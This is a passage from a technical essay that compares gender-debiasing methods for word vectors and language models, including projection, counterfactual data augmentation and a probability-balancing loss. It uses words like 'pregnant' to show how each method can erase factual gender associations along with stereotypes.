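$w^{(a)}$ is the vector without its last number, and $v_g$ is the gender direction in the remaining numbers. The program computes $v_g$ by averaging the differences between the two words' vectors in each listed pair. The constants $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_e$, both 0.8, weight the two extra terms.

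Only $v_g$ depends on pairs. $J_D$ needs a group of male words and a group of female words, but the words don't have to be matched. Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by dictionary definition, so "womb" can go into the female group without a partner, and training then makes the last number in its vector strongly female. This improves on any method that has to pair the word or leave it out.

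"Pregnant" may still be classed as neutral, for the same reason that it probably missed the 2016 list. In that case $J_E$ pushes gender out of most of its vector. But its last number can still lean female, and $J_G$ pushes it that way because "pregnant" and "she" often occur together. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for "doctor" and "housekeeper", which are neutral by definition but still leaned in opposite directions in the last number.

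GN-GloVe probably stores the link between "pregnant" and women in the last number of each vector, along with the stereotype about housekeepers, so a user can only keep both or delete both. In a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, a program using ordinary GloVe vectors scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that went against them. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 with GN-GloVe after deleting the last number, and 15.7 with hard debiasing.

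Another of their tests shows what can happen to gendered words that a list-maker overlooks. Each question offers four word pairs, and the program must pick the one that matches "he" and "she", such as "waiter" and "waitress". On 440 questions, GN-GloVe was right 97.7% of the time, hard debiasing 84.1% and ordinary GloVe 80.2%. Forty of the questions used two pairs that weren't among GN-GloVe's training examples. On those, GN-GloVe scored 75% and ordinary GloVe 57.5%, but hard debiasing fell to 25%. The most likely explanation is that these words weren't on the exempt list either, so hard debiasing had neutralised them. The evidence is thin because it involves only two pairs, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

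Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, took a more gradual approach. They trained small language models and added a penalty to the usual goal of predicting the next word:

$$\mathcal{L}_B = \lambda\,\|NB\|_F^2$$

The matrix $N$ contains the vectors of all the words that should be unbiased. $B$ contains the gender directions, which the program recalculates during training from the differences between paired words' vectors. The formula squares each word's component along those directions and adds the results, so the penalty is zero only if no word in $N$ has a gender component. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to predicting text well.

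Bordia and Bowman print only lists of pairs, such as "king" and "queen", and don't list the words in $N$. If $N$ is every other word, it includes "pregnant", "womb" and "prostate", and no list exempts them.

The penalty doesn't completely remove a word's gender, because the model is also trained to predict text, and the association between "she" and "pregnant" helps it do so. Bordia and Bowman applied the penalty only to the model's input word vectors, and they note that other parts of the model can still learn biases. Those parts can presumably learn the facts about pregnancy too.

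One word in their tables, "expecting", comes close to a test. They scored each word by how likely it is to occur near female words divided by how likely it is to occur near male ones, and took the logarithm of that ratio, so a score of 0 means no lean. In their CNN and Daily Mail articles, "expecting" scores 1.01, no doubt partly because newspapers write about pregnant celebrities. In text from a model trained without the penalty, it scored 1.07. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it scored 0.12. "Makeup" fell in much the same way, from 1.63 to 0.22.

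"Expecting" also has an ordinary sense that applies to anyone, and the scores are noisy, with "expecting" back up to 0.53 at a $\lambda$ of 0.8. But if the scores are at all reliable, the penalty weakened a partly factual association about as much as it weakened a stereotype. Raising $\lambda$ also reduced overall bias only up to a point. Bordia and Bowman measured overall bias by calculating how closely the gender leanings of words in the generated text followed their leanings in the news articles. That figure fell from 0.22 with no penalty to 0.14 at a $\lambda$ of 0.5, then rose to 0.21 at a $\lambda$ of 1.

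### The neighbours still show it

All these methods define bias as a component along a gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used the published vectors from hard debiasing and GN-GloVe to test whether removing that component removes the bias.

They excluded the words that each method lists as gendered, then took the 500 remaining words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". A program then sorted the debiased vectors of these 1,000 words into two groups by closeness, without any information about gender. If debiasing had worked, the groups would have matched the old leanings about half the time, as expected by chance. For hard debiasing, they matched 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors. For GN-GloVe, the figure was 85.6%, compared with 100%.

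They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict from a debiased vector whether the word had originally leaned male or female, and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time for hard debiasing and 96.53% for GN-GloVe. With the original vectors, accuracy was over 98% in both cases.

If two words each have a gender component of 0.3, that component contributes only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, to their inner product. Removing it lowers their similarity by 0.09 (before rescaling to length 1) and leaves the other 299 dimensions unchanged. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which have moved in the same way. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide bias.

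Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation for why debiasing with a handful of pairs leaves plenty of gender information behind. Their proof covers only the pairs that define the direction. Making a word neutral between "man" and "woman" doesn't guarantee that it is neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the difference between those two words may point in a slightly different direction.

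The five words that had leaned most towards "she" were "breastfeeding", "mums", "petite", "bra" and "sassy". The first two are not stereotypes and were in the test only because the exempt lists had missed them, so some of the gender that Gonen and Goldberg recovered was factual. Such words are probably a small minority of the thousand, and the main result would very likely hold without them. But the 92.5% doesn't measure stereotypes alone, and a method would have to remove the factual link between "breastfeeding" and women to get a perfect score on this test.

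Hard debiasing removes useful gender information from the vector for "pregnant" but leaves information that an employer might misuse. The vector ends up no closer to "she" than to "he", so comparing those distances doesn't help a program with tasks such as choosing a pronoun. But "pregnant" is still close to words such as "womb" and "maternity", which are exempt from debiasing and openly female, and to "breastfeeding", which isn't exempt but is close to other female-leaning words. A program that learns from whole vectors, such as one that screens job applications, could therefore still use "pregnant" as a sign that the applicant is a woman.

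Removing more directions doesn't solve this. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated the experiment of removing directions one after another on three kinds of word vector. The main direction accounted for only about 48% of the variation between pairs, and ten directions for more than 93%. Removing the main direction brought the gender component of neutral words almost to zero, but neither this nor removing more directions reliably reduced the score on a standard association test, which compares how close two groups of words are to two other groups. Each extra removal shifted the vectors further and tended to change which words were neighbours. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the association test overestimates bias, so the lack of a reliable reduction isn't conclusive by itself, but the clustering result doesn't depend on the test.

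Another method, from *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020), pushes a word away from any neighbour whose closeness seems to come from gender, while keeping the word near its original position. By the paper's own measure, it reduced such closeness by at least 42% more than earlier methods did.

This makes sense for "nurse" and "receptionist", but it makes the choice of words to protect even more important. Apart from names and other special cases, Kumar and colleagues protect a word only if more than half of their dictionaries define it with a gendered term. They used two, WordNet and Oxford, so both must define it that way. "Beard" is one of their examples of a word to protect. If either dictionary defines "pregnant" without a gendered term, the method treats it like "nurse" and may push it away from "womb" and "breastfeeding". Hard debiasing leaves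 most of those associations in place.

### Where projection survives

Subtracting a vector's component along some direction is called projection. Few new systems use fixed word vectors, but the WEFE package still includes hard debiasing. Researchers have also applied projection to the activations of large language models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for each piece of text.

Some of this work follows the 2016 method closely. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) feeds a model short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtracts the resulting activations, and finds the main direction among the differences. Other work no longer needs pairs. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) studied Spanish and French, where every noun has a grammatical gender, even nouns for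 things. The Spanish noun "luna" (moon), for example, is feminine and has no masculine counterpart. They collected about 6,000 such nouns in each language and took the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors, which gave a cleaner direction than two more elaborate techniques did. They also criticise the older methods for applying the same operation to every word, whether its gender is a stereotype or essential to what the sentence is about.

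Many newer methods still remove a direction. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) does this at every position in the text, in five models, although its directions come from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers instead of gendered words. An operation applied at every position exempts no words, so it affects "pregnant" in the same way as "nurse".

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models screening job applicants favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. They located gender and race directions from the average activations for each group. Removing these directions left some models unable to give a valid answer, so they instead moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought the bias below 2.5% in every case and usually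 below 1%. Losing the link between pregnancy and women does little harm in this task, since a recruiter shouldn't be using it anyway.

Gender is as hard to erase from these models as it was from word vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried several ways of shifting the activations of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, from one gender to the other. Before any change, a classifier could identify the original gender 78.1% of the time. Three simpler edits made the model favour words of the new gender, but a freshly trained classifier then identified the original gender more often, 89% to 99% of the time. A more complex, nonlinear edit brought the figure down to 63.3%, but it also made the person's profession harder to identify, with the classifier's success rate falling from 56.2% to 49.5%.

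## Swapping gendered words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) edits the text a model learns from, unlike the methods in the previous section, which edit the numbers inside the model. If the text mentions as many male nurses as female ones, a model can't learn from it that nurses are women.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues proposed CDA in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, describe the simplest version before improving on it. It has three steps:

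1. Find every word in the text that is on a list of 124 gender pairs.
2. Make a copy of the text and swap each of those words for its partner, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen".
3. Append the copy to the original and train the model on both.

The second step is harder than it looks, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". A fuller version by Lu and colleagues checks each word's part of speech, so it correctly turns "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". It also leaves a gendered word unchanged if the word refers to someone with a proper name, so that a text about Queen Elizabeth doesn't produce a copy that calls her a king.

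Neither version changes "pregnant", only the pronouns around it.

### Counting the effect

Suppose "pregnant" occurs near "she" 98 times in a training text and near "he" twice. A copy of the text that swaps "she" and "he" adds 2 occurrences near "she" and 98 near "he", so the combined text has 100 of each.

If "nurse" had started with the same counts, it would have ended with the same counts too, and for "nurse" that is the point of the exercise. A word with a partner comes out differently. Say that "queen" also occurs near "she" 98 times and near "he" twice, and that "king" is its mirror image. The copy turns the 98 cases of "he" near "king" into "she" near "queen", and the 2 cases of "she" near "king" into "he" near "queen":

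| Word | Near "she" before | Near "he" before | Near "she" after | Near "he" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 98 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| pregnant | 98 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| queen | 98 | 2 | 196 | 4 |

"Queen" keeps its gender association because CDA swaps it with its partner, "king", when it swaps the pronoun. A word keeps its factual gender under CDA only if it has a partner on the list.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested word vectors on 506 analogies about family words, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Vectors trained on newspaper text got 9.3% of them wrong. Swapping gendered words in the text before training lowered that error rate, while the best version of hard debiasing raised it to 27.1%. But all the words in such analogies have partners, so the test couldn't show what swapping does to words like "pregnant".

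Language models learn probabilities, which also depend on how common each pronoun is. Suppose "she" occurs 10,000 times in the original text and "he" 20,000 times. Then the chance of finding "pregnant" near each pronoun is

$$P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{she}) = \frac{98}{10{,}000} = 0.98\% \qquad P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{he}) = \frac{2}{20{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

In the combined text, each pronoun occurs 30,000 times, and 100 of those occurrences are near "pregnant":

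$$P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{she}) = P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{he}) = \frac{100}{30{,}000} \approx 0.33\%$$

"Pregnant" used to be 98 times as likely near "she" as near "he", and now the pronoun makes no difference. The figure for "she" has fallen by about two thirds, while the figure for "he" has risen 33-fold. The same thing happens to any word $w$ that isn't on the list, whatever its original counts $c$:

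$$P(w\mid\text{she}) = P(w\mid\text{he}) = \frac{c(w,\text{she}) + c(w,\text{he})}{c(\text{she}) + c(\text{he})}$$

CDA therefore produces text similar to the imaginary text that Ethayarajh and colleagues used to explain hard debiasing. A model trained on it could still learn to associate pregnancy with wombs and midwives, because those words stay together in the copy, but the text would contain little to link any of them with women.

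The rule about proper names reduces this effect by accident. If 40 of the 98 sentences are about women with names, those 40 stay the same in the copy, and the final counts are 140 near "she" and 60 near "he". But the rule also preserves stereotypes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text about Tom, in which "he" is a successful and powerful executive. Because "he" stays the same in the copy, the link between men and executives occurs twice as often as before.

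### Swapping names, and substituting instead of adding

Hall Maudslay and colleagues dealt with this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how strongly they belong to one gender and how common they are. If "John" were paired with "Taylor", which both men and women use, a male Taylor would become John and stay male. If "James" were paired with the much rarer "Sybil", "Sybil" would mostly occur in text originally written about men, and a model could learn to treat it as a man's name.

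Swapping names as well as gendered words reduced stereotypes much more than swapping gendered words alone. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the clustering test from *Lipstick on a Pig*, which checks whether words that leaned toward the same gender before debiasing still group together. Their best method reduced this grouping by 58% in newspaper text and 39% in Wikipedia, although a classifier could still recover a word's original lean 88.9% of the time in Wikipedia. For "pregnant", however, swapping names removes the accidental protection. The training text now includes a copy of "Elizabeth is pregnant" with a man's name, and the count returns to 100 near each pronoun.

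They also stopped duplicating the text. In a doubled collection, unlike in natural text, nearly every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs just once. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, uses a coin toss for each document to decide whether to replace it with its swapped version, so about half the documents stay as they are. Swapping whole documents keeps a character from changing gender halfway through a story. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, note that nobody had shown the odd statistics of doubled text to do any harm, but substitution also makes training faster because there is less text.

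On average, substitution leaves "pregnant" with 50 occurrences near each pronoun. Each pronoun now occurs about 15,000 times, so the probability is again 0.33%. But CDA keeps every true sentence and adds a doubtful one beside it, whereas substitution deletes the true sentences in each document it swaps.

Substitution also leaves more to chance. If the 100 sentences come from 100 documents, the split will usually be somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. But rare words tend to appear many times in a few documents. If 60 of the sentences, all with "she", come from a single guide to childbirth, one coin toss decides all 60. The likely result is then about 80 near "she" and 20 near "he", or the reverse, in which case pregnancy would be mentioned near "he" four times as often as near "she".

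In their conclusion, Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that biological terms such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" "do not lend themselves to pairing". They list this and dubious pairs such as "manager" and "manageress" among the limitations of every method they compared, and don't propose a solution.

### Mixing the predictions

Another variant swaps the text and also changes what the model should predict. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) used distillation, which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Normally, the small model learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. Gupta and colleagues computed the teacher's probabilities for both the original text and a swapped copy, then trained the small model to match a combination of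 the two.

They tried four ways of doing this. Suppose that the teacher gives "pregnant" a probability of 0.98% after "She is" and 0.01% after "He is". These are the targets for the small model, before the program rescales the probabilities of all the words to add up to 100%:

| How the program combines the two | "pregnant" after "She is" | "pregnant" after "He is" |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98% | 0.01% |
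| Takes the larger | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| Averages the probabilities | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Averages their logarithms | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Exchanges them | 0.01% | 0.98% |

The first three combinations erase the difference between women and men, and the last one reverses it. Gupta and colleagues preferred taking the larger value because it gave the most consistent results. This is sensible for a word like "engineer", since it gives women the same chance of being engineers as men, but it also gives men the same chance of being pregnant as women.

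The small model also learns from the real next word in the training text, which pulls it back towards the facts. But the fairest version of the small model also trained on swapped copies, so part of that text was counterfactual too. Gupta and colleagues measured fairness by having the model continue sentences about professions. They counted male-leaning and female-leaning continuations for each group of professions and divided the smaller number by the larger, so a score of 1 means an even split. The average score rose from 0.49 with ordinary distillation to 0.90 with mixed predictions and swapped copies. Professions are the right place to look for stereotypes, but this test doesn't measure whether the model has also lost the facts about pregnancy.

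### How often swaps go wrong

Gupta and colleagues also checked 500 randomly chosen swapped sentences by hand and judged 22 (4.4%) incorrect. Most of the errors were mismatched pronouns. For example, one swapped baseball report kept Onelki Garcia's male name but called him "she". Given the sample size, the true error rate could plausibly be about 3% to 7%. They argue that the method reduces bias despite such errors, and their results for professions support this.

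But an average over all topics says little about rare ones. Let $s$ be the share of swapped sentences that depend on facts about the body, $e_b$ the error rate in those sentences, and $e_o$ the error rate in the others. The overall error rate is

$$e = s\,e_b + (1-s)\,e_o$$

Gupta and colleagues didn't divide their errors by topic, but an example with invented figures shows how a program that seems reliable on web pages could be useless on medical notes. If one swapped sentence in 200 is about pregnancy, prostate disease or something similar, and all of those go wrong along with 3.9% of the others, the overall error rate is 4.4%, the same as in the real sample. A sample of 500 would contain only two or three of the sentences about bodies, which would be easy to miss among the pronoun errors. In records from a maternity hospital, perhaps 40% of the swapped sentences would depend on the patient's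 body, and the same program's error rate would be about 42%.

Mismatched pronouns mostly add noise because they are scattered across many subjects, while swapped sentences about pregnancy all push the model in the same direction. A reviewer looking mainly for broken grammar might also miss "He is pregnant", which is grammatical.

Even a listed word can be swapped wrongly. The list used by Gupta and colleagues pairs "maternity" with "paternity" and "maternal" with "paternal". These swaps work for parental leave, but they would turn a maternity ward into a paternity ward, which doesn't exist, and maternal mortality into paternal mortality, which would have to mean something else.

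Other words have a partner in one sense but not in another. Tokpo and Calders ran the program by Hall Maudslay and colleagues on a biography of a woman who had received "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy", and the program changed this to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". "Bachelor" needs no partner when it means a degree, but the program's list of word pairs records only spelling, so the program can't distinguish the degree from the unmarried man. Tokpo and Calders use the example again in *FairFlow*.

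### Languages that mark gender on adjectives

English adjectives don't change with gender, but many Spanish ones do. "La vecina está cansada" means that the neighbour, a woman, is tired. Swapping only the noun and its article gives "El vecino está cansada", which is ungrammatical because the adjective is still feminine.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) designed a form of CDA for such languages in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. According to Tokpo and Calders, the method uses the sentence's structure and each word's dictionary form and grammatical tags. In outline, the program changes the gender of a noun, finds the other words that have to agree with it, and gives them new endings. This last step, called re-inflection, produces the correct "El vecino está cansado".

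Re-inflection changes the Spanish sentence "La vecina está embarazada" ("The neighbor is pregnant") to "El vecino está embarazado", which makes the neighbor male. The result is grammatical, but the program has created a masculine counterpart for a word that rarely needs one. Spanish inflection rules produce this form automatically, whereas an English list of word pairs leaves "pregnant" without a partner.

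This also makes the damage harder to detect. Suppose the original text has 98 uses of "embarazada", all about women, and 2 of "embarazado", both about men. After augmentation, it has 100 of each. "Embarazada" still occurs only with women, so a researcher who tests whether the word leans female will find nothing wrong. But the text now describes men as pregnant as often as women. The researcher would notice this only by comparing how often the two forms occur.

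In Spanish, "útero" (womb) is grammatically masculine and "próstata" (prostate) is feminine, so the gender of a body-part noun doesn't show the sex of the person it belongs to. A program therefore has to swap only nouns for people. But it then turns "el útero de la paciente" (the female patient's womb) into "el útero del paciente", which gives the womb to a male patient, or at best to a patient of unspecified sex.

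### Discarding the bad copies

The most direct repair is to throw away any altered copy that makes no sense. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Counter-GAP*, while building a test of whether models understand pronouns equally well for men and women. They took passages from 1,575 works of fiction, made three altered versions of each, and asked crowd workers to mark whom a pronoun referred to. They also told the workers to report anything that contradicted common sense, giving the example "a man gives birth".

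A worker following those instructions would presumably report "He is pregnant". One could then delete that copy from the training set and keep the original. If "pregnant" first appeared 98 times near "she" and 2 times near "he", the program would keep all 100 originals and the 2 copies that became "she", but delete the 98 that became "he". "Pregnant" would then appear 100 times near "she" and 2 times near "he", so the text would still associate pregnancy with women.

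The drawback is the human labour. Three people read each of Xie and colleagues' 10,340 passages, which comprised 2,585 originals and their altered versions. Ten passages took about half an hour, so the total was roughly 1,550 hours. Most of that time probably went on the pronouns, but even a quick check would be impractical for the billions of words in a modern training set.

Discarding swapped copies also keeps some stereotypes. For example, the swapped copy of "The nurse said she was pregnant" would weaken the link between nurses and women, but a reviewer would reject it because it says "he was pregnant". In text about childbirth, reviewers might discard most of the copies, which would leave stereotypes about mothers in place.

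Xie and colleagues don't report how many passages they dropped for contradicting common sense. They also used CDA to debias four models, but they don't describe checking the swapped training text for such passages. Swapping names as well as gendered words worked best. For the base version of BERT, it reduced their main measure of bias from 4.79 percentage points to 1.85. But they had removed impossible sentences from the test, so it couldn't measure whether the training had made the models less accurate about pregnancy.

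### Training a program to rewrite

A program that rewrites whole sentences can use context, which a word list can't. Tokpo and Calders (2023) trained one without any human examples. They first swapped words using the program by Hall Maudslay and colleagues. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot out-of-place words, then removed any that looked wrong, and another model, BART, filled the gaps. A classifier discarded texts that still read as the original gender. Finally, they trained a second copy of BART to turn the original texts into the corrected ones.

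Swapping the gendered word in "She is pregnant" gives "He is pregnant", which could lead to three outcomes. ELECTRA might leave it unchanged. It might remove "He", in which case BART would probably restore "She" and the classifier would then discard the sentence, which would be a good result. Or it might remove "pregnant", and BART would write something likelier, such as "He is married". This is fluent and possible, but no longer a version of the original sentence.

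Tokpo and Calders don't test such a sentence, but one of their examples shows the third kind of outcome. In it, a woman called Amy has a Bachelor of Nursing degree. The word list turns this into "his Spinster of Nursing", and the trained program turns it into "his Master of Nursing". The program's version reads well but changes the degree from a bachelor's to a master's.

Their main measure of quality, perplexity, wouldn't detect this. Perplexity is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. On a set of online comments, the rewritten versions scored 92.8, compared with 109.5 for swapped text and 100.8 for the human originals. Rewriting "He is pregnant" as "He is married" would very likely improve the score.

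Using a language model to find words that look out of place also carries a risk, because ELECTRA learned from ordinary text, in which male midwives are rare too. If it removes "pregnant" from "He is pregnant" because men and pregnancy seldom appear together, it may remove "midwife" from "He is a midwife" for the same reason, and that is the kind of sentence CDA exists to create. On short biographies, the program reduced the gap between men and women in predicting professions from 0.105 with the original text to 0.043, slightly lower than the 0.045 from word swapping, so this problem can't have been overwhelming there.

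The 2023 paper doesn't discuss words without partners. *FairFlow*, published in 2024, uses the same correction step and treats such words as neutral. Tokpo and Calders advise caution with any counterfactual method where facts are essential, which would include medicine.

### A rewriter that changes the person and keeps the body

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Rebecca Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human rewrites instead. (A different Qian proposed training models to give paired words equal probability.) They paid 524 crowd workers to rewrite 98,583 passages, changing one person's gender, race or age while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. The model, which they call the perturber, takes a passage, a word that refers to someone in it, and a target such as "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and changes every mention of that person to match the target.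 Its rewrites were closer to human ones than those of two rule-based programs, scoring 86.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 80.6 and 72.3.

The perturber should leave a passage alone if no valid change is possible. Qian, Ross and colleagues decided that sentences about the body, such as "She is pregnant", can still be changed. After some of their crowd workers and early readers asked what to do about body parts, they chose to change the person's gender and leave the body as it was, so as to include transgender people. Such examples seemed to be rare in the samples they looked at.

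Of the papers behind these repairs, this one considers the problem most directly, and it reaches the opposite conclusion from Counter-GAP on whether "He is pregnant" is an error or an acceptable sentence. The sentence is true of some people, which is a good reason not to delete every sentence like it, but not a reason to make it as common as "She is pregnant".

The published procedure could make it more common. It replaces each passage that contains a suitable word, and it picks the new gender at random from the ones the person doesn't already have. Suppose that each of the 100 sentences about pregnancy is a separate passage, and the pronoun is the only word the program can change. About half of the 98 women would become men and the other half non-binary or unspecified, leaving roughly 49 cases of "he", 50 of "they" and 1 of "she". Real passages are longer and mention other people, so the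 program might change one of them instead, or change someone's age or race. Many of the pregnant women would therefore still be women afterward, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

Qian, Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their approach weakens associations whether or not they are stereotypes, because deciding which ones are harmful is often subjective. They leave more selective methods to future work.

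Their non-binary option suggests a better repair. "They are pregnant" is true of anyone who is pregnant, since "they" can refer to a person of any gender. If a program added only this version of each sentence, the counts would be 98 for "she", 2 for "he" and 100 for "they". The training text would then mention many pregnant people without giving their gender, but the contrast between "she" and "he" would remain. Nobody seems to have tested this on unpaired words.

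### Asking a large model

A large language model can rewrite a sentence from instructions alone. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders compared a few rewrites by ChatGPT and Llama 3 with their own. ChatGPT did well. In a biography of a woman who had won Miss Ukraine-Earth and Miss Earth, it changed "Miss" to "Mr.", which the word list had failed to do. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the titles to "Mister Ukraine-Hero" and "Mister Hero". Asked to change a man's religion from Catholic to Muslim, Llama wrote that he had converted from Islam to Islam.

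None of the published samples concerns pregnancy or anatomy. A large model has one clear advantage with such sentences: a user can instruct it when to leave them unchanged. The instructions for rewriting personal stories, described earlier, included such a rule. "She is pregnant" should stay unchanged because there is no second character who could take over the pregnancy.

ChatGPT similarly left the names of some public figures unchanged, which could leave a sentence with mismatched pronouns. Tokpo and Calders count this as an inconsistency but note that it may preserve facts better. The same approach would suit "pregnant". If the model returned all 100 sentences unchanged and the program appended them, "pregnant" would occur near "she" 196 times and near "he" 4 times, the same as "queen".

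## Training a model to give paired words equal probability

CDA doubles the training text, which slows training. In the 2019 work that identified "pregnant" as a problem, Qian and colleagues instead kept the original text and changed the training objective. Their method penalises a model whenever it gives the two words of a gender pair different probabilities.

### The penalty

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so it is small when the model predicted well. Qian and colleagues added a second term:

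$$L^B(t) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big|\log P_t(f_i) - \log P_t(m_i)\big|$$

$G$ is the number of gender pairs, and $P_t(f_i)$ and $P_t(m_i)$ are the probabilities of the female and male words of the $i$-th pair at position $t$. If the two are equal, their logarithms cancel out and that pair adds nothing. Training minimises the average of both terms over all $T$ positions:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(L^{CE}(t) + \lambda L^B(t)\Big)$$

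The constant $\lambda$ sets how much balance between paired words matters compared with predicting the text well. At 0, this is ordinary training.

The penalty applies at every position, whatever the earlier words were, and it is largest where the context best justifies a gender. Suppose the text ends in "the pregnant", and the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.40 and "man" 0.001. The pair contributes log 0.40 − log 0.001, or about 6.0, before averaging. In a neutral context where "woman" has a probability of 0.02 and "man" 0.03, it contributes about 0.4.

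But a large penalty doesn't necessarily mean a large change to the model. Training depends on how much the loss would fall if the model changed slightly. A model calculates a raw score $z$ for every word and then converts the scores to probabilities, and the conversion has a convenient property:

$$\big|\log P(f) - \log P(m)\big| = |z_f - z_m|$$

Narrowing the gap between two scores by one unit saves the same amount whether the gap is 6 or 2. If a model could adjust its predictions for each context separately, the lowest total loss would come from moving $\lambda/G$ of probability from the likelier word of each pair to the other, or just enough to make them equal if they are already close. With $\lambda$ at 1 and 223 pairs, $\lambda/G$ is about 0.0045:

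| Context | Before: "woman" | Before: "man" | After: "woman" | After: "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the pregnant" | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.3955 | 0.0055 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0245 | 0.0255 |

"Woman" is still about 72 times as likely as "man" after "the pregnant", down from 400 times. So in this ideal case, the penalty does much less harm than you would expect from its size.

"Woman" is protected here because it is a common word in that context, not because of biology. If "she" had a probability of 0.50 after a sentence about a nurse and "he" had 0.05, that stereotype would survive too. Rare words are not protected. If "congresswoman" had a probability of 0.0001 after "the pregnant" and "congressman" had almost none, the penalty would make their probabilities equal.

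The reverse case looks better because "pregnant" has no partner, so no term in the sum contains its probability. After "she is", the formula compares the probabilities of paired words such as "actress" and "actor", but it doesn't compare the probability of "pregnant" after "she is" with its probability after "he is". The training text still links pregnancy with women, so the model can still learn this link. CDA removes most of it from the text.

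### The experiment

Qian and colleagues trained LSTMs on a random 5% of 219,506 Daily Mail articles, a sample of about 8.25 million words and punctuation marks. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Each trained model then wrote 10,000 documents of 500 words.

Four scores measure bias. The co-occurrence score measures how unevenly words appear near male and female words in the documents, and an adjusted version accounts for one gender being mentioned more often overall. The other two scores use fixed sentences about gender-neutral occupations. One compares the probabilities of paired words after openings like "The doctor is a", and the other compares the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and "She is a". A score of 0 means no difference between the genders. Lower perplexity is better.

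| Training | Co-occurrence | Adjusted co-occurrence | Gendered word after occupation | Occupation after gendered word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The articles themselves) | 0.340 | 0.213 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.447 | 97.762 | 117.8 |
| Embedding penalty | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.861 | 108.740 | 114.4 |
| CDA | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.703 | 56.820 | 118.0 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 9.306 | 118.6 |
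| $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 0.013 | 2.326 | 118.7 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 1.159 | 120.3 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.8 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.001 | 1.448 | 119.8 |
| $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 121.0 |
| $\lambda$ = 2 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.471 | 123.2 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.5 with CDA | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.000 | 0.153 | 118.0 |

Ordinary training exaggerated the bias in the articles, raising the score from 0.340 to 0.531. With $\lambda$ at 1, the score fell to 0.218, while perplexity rose by less than 3%. Bordia and Bowman's embedding penalty made three of the four bias scores worse. CDA did slightly better than the new loss on co-occurrence but much worse on occupations. Combining CDA with the new loss gave the best result on every bias score.

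Even a $\lambda$ of 0.01 removed most of the bias in gendered words after occupations. That fits the arithmetic above, since the words in most of the 223 pairs are very unlikely after "The doctor is a", and a small $\lambda$ is enough to equalise rare words.

The figures for occupations after gendered words can't be the averages that the published formula describes. An average of 97.762 would mean that one probability was typically more than $10^{42}$ times the other. The program may have added up the pairs' values instead of averaging them, in which case dividing 97.762 by 223 gives a believable average of 0.44. Either way, the figure fell by 99% with $\lambda$ at 1.

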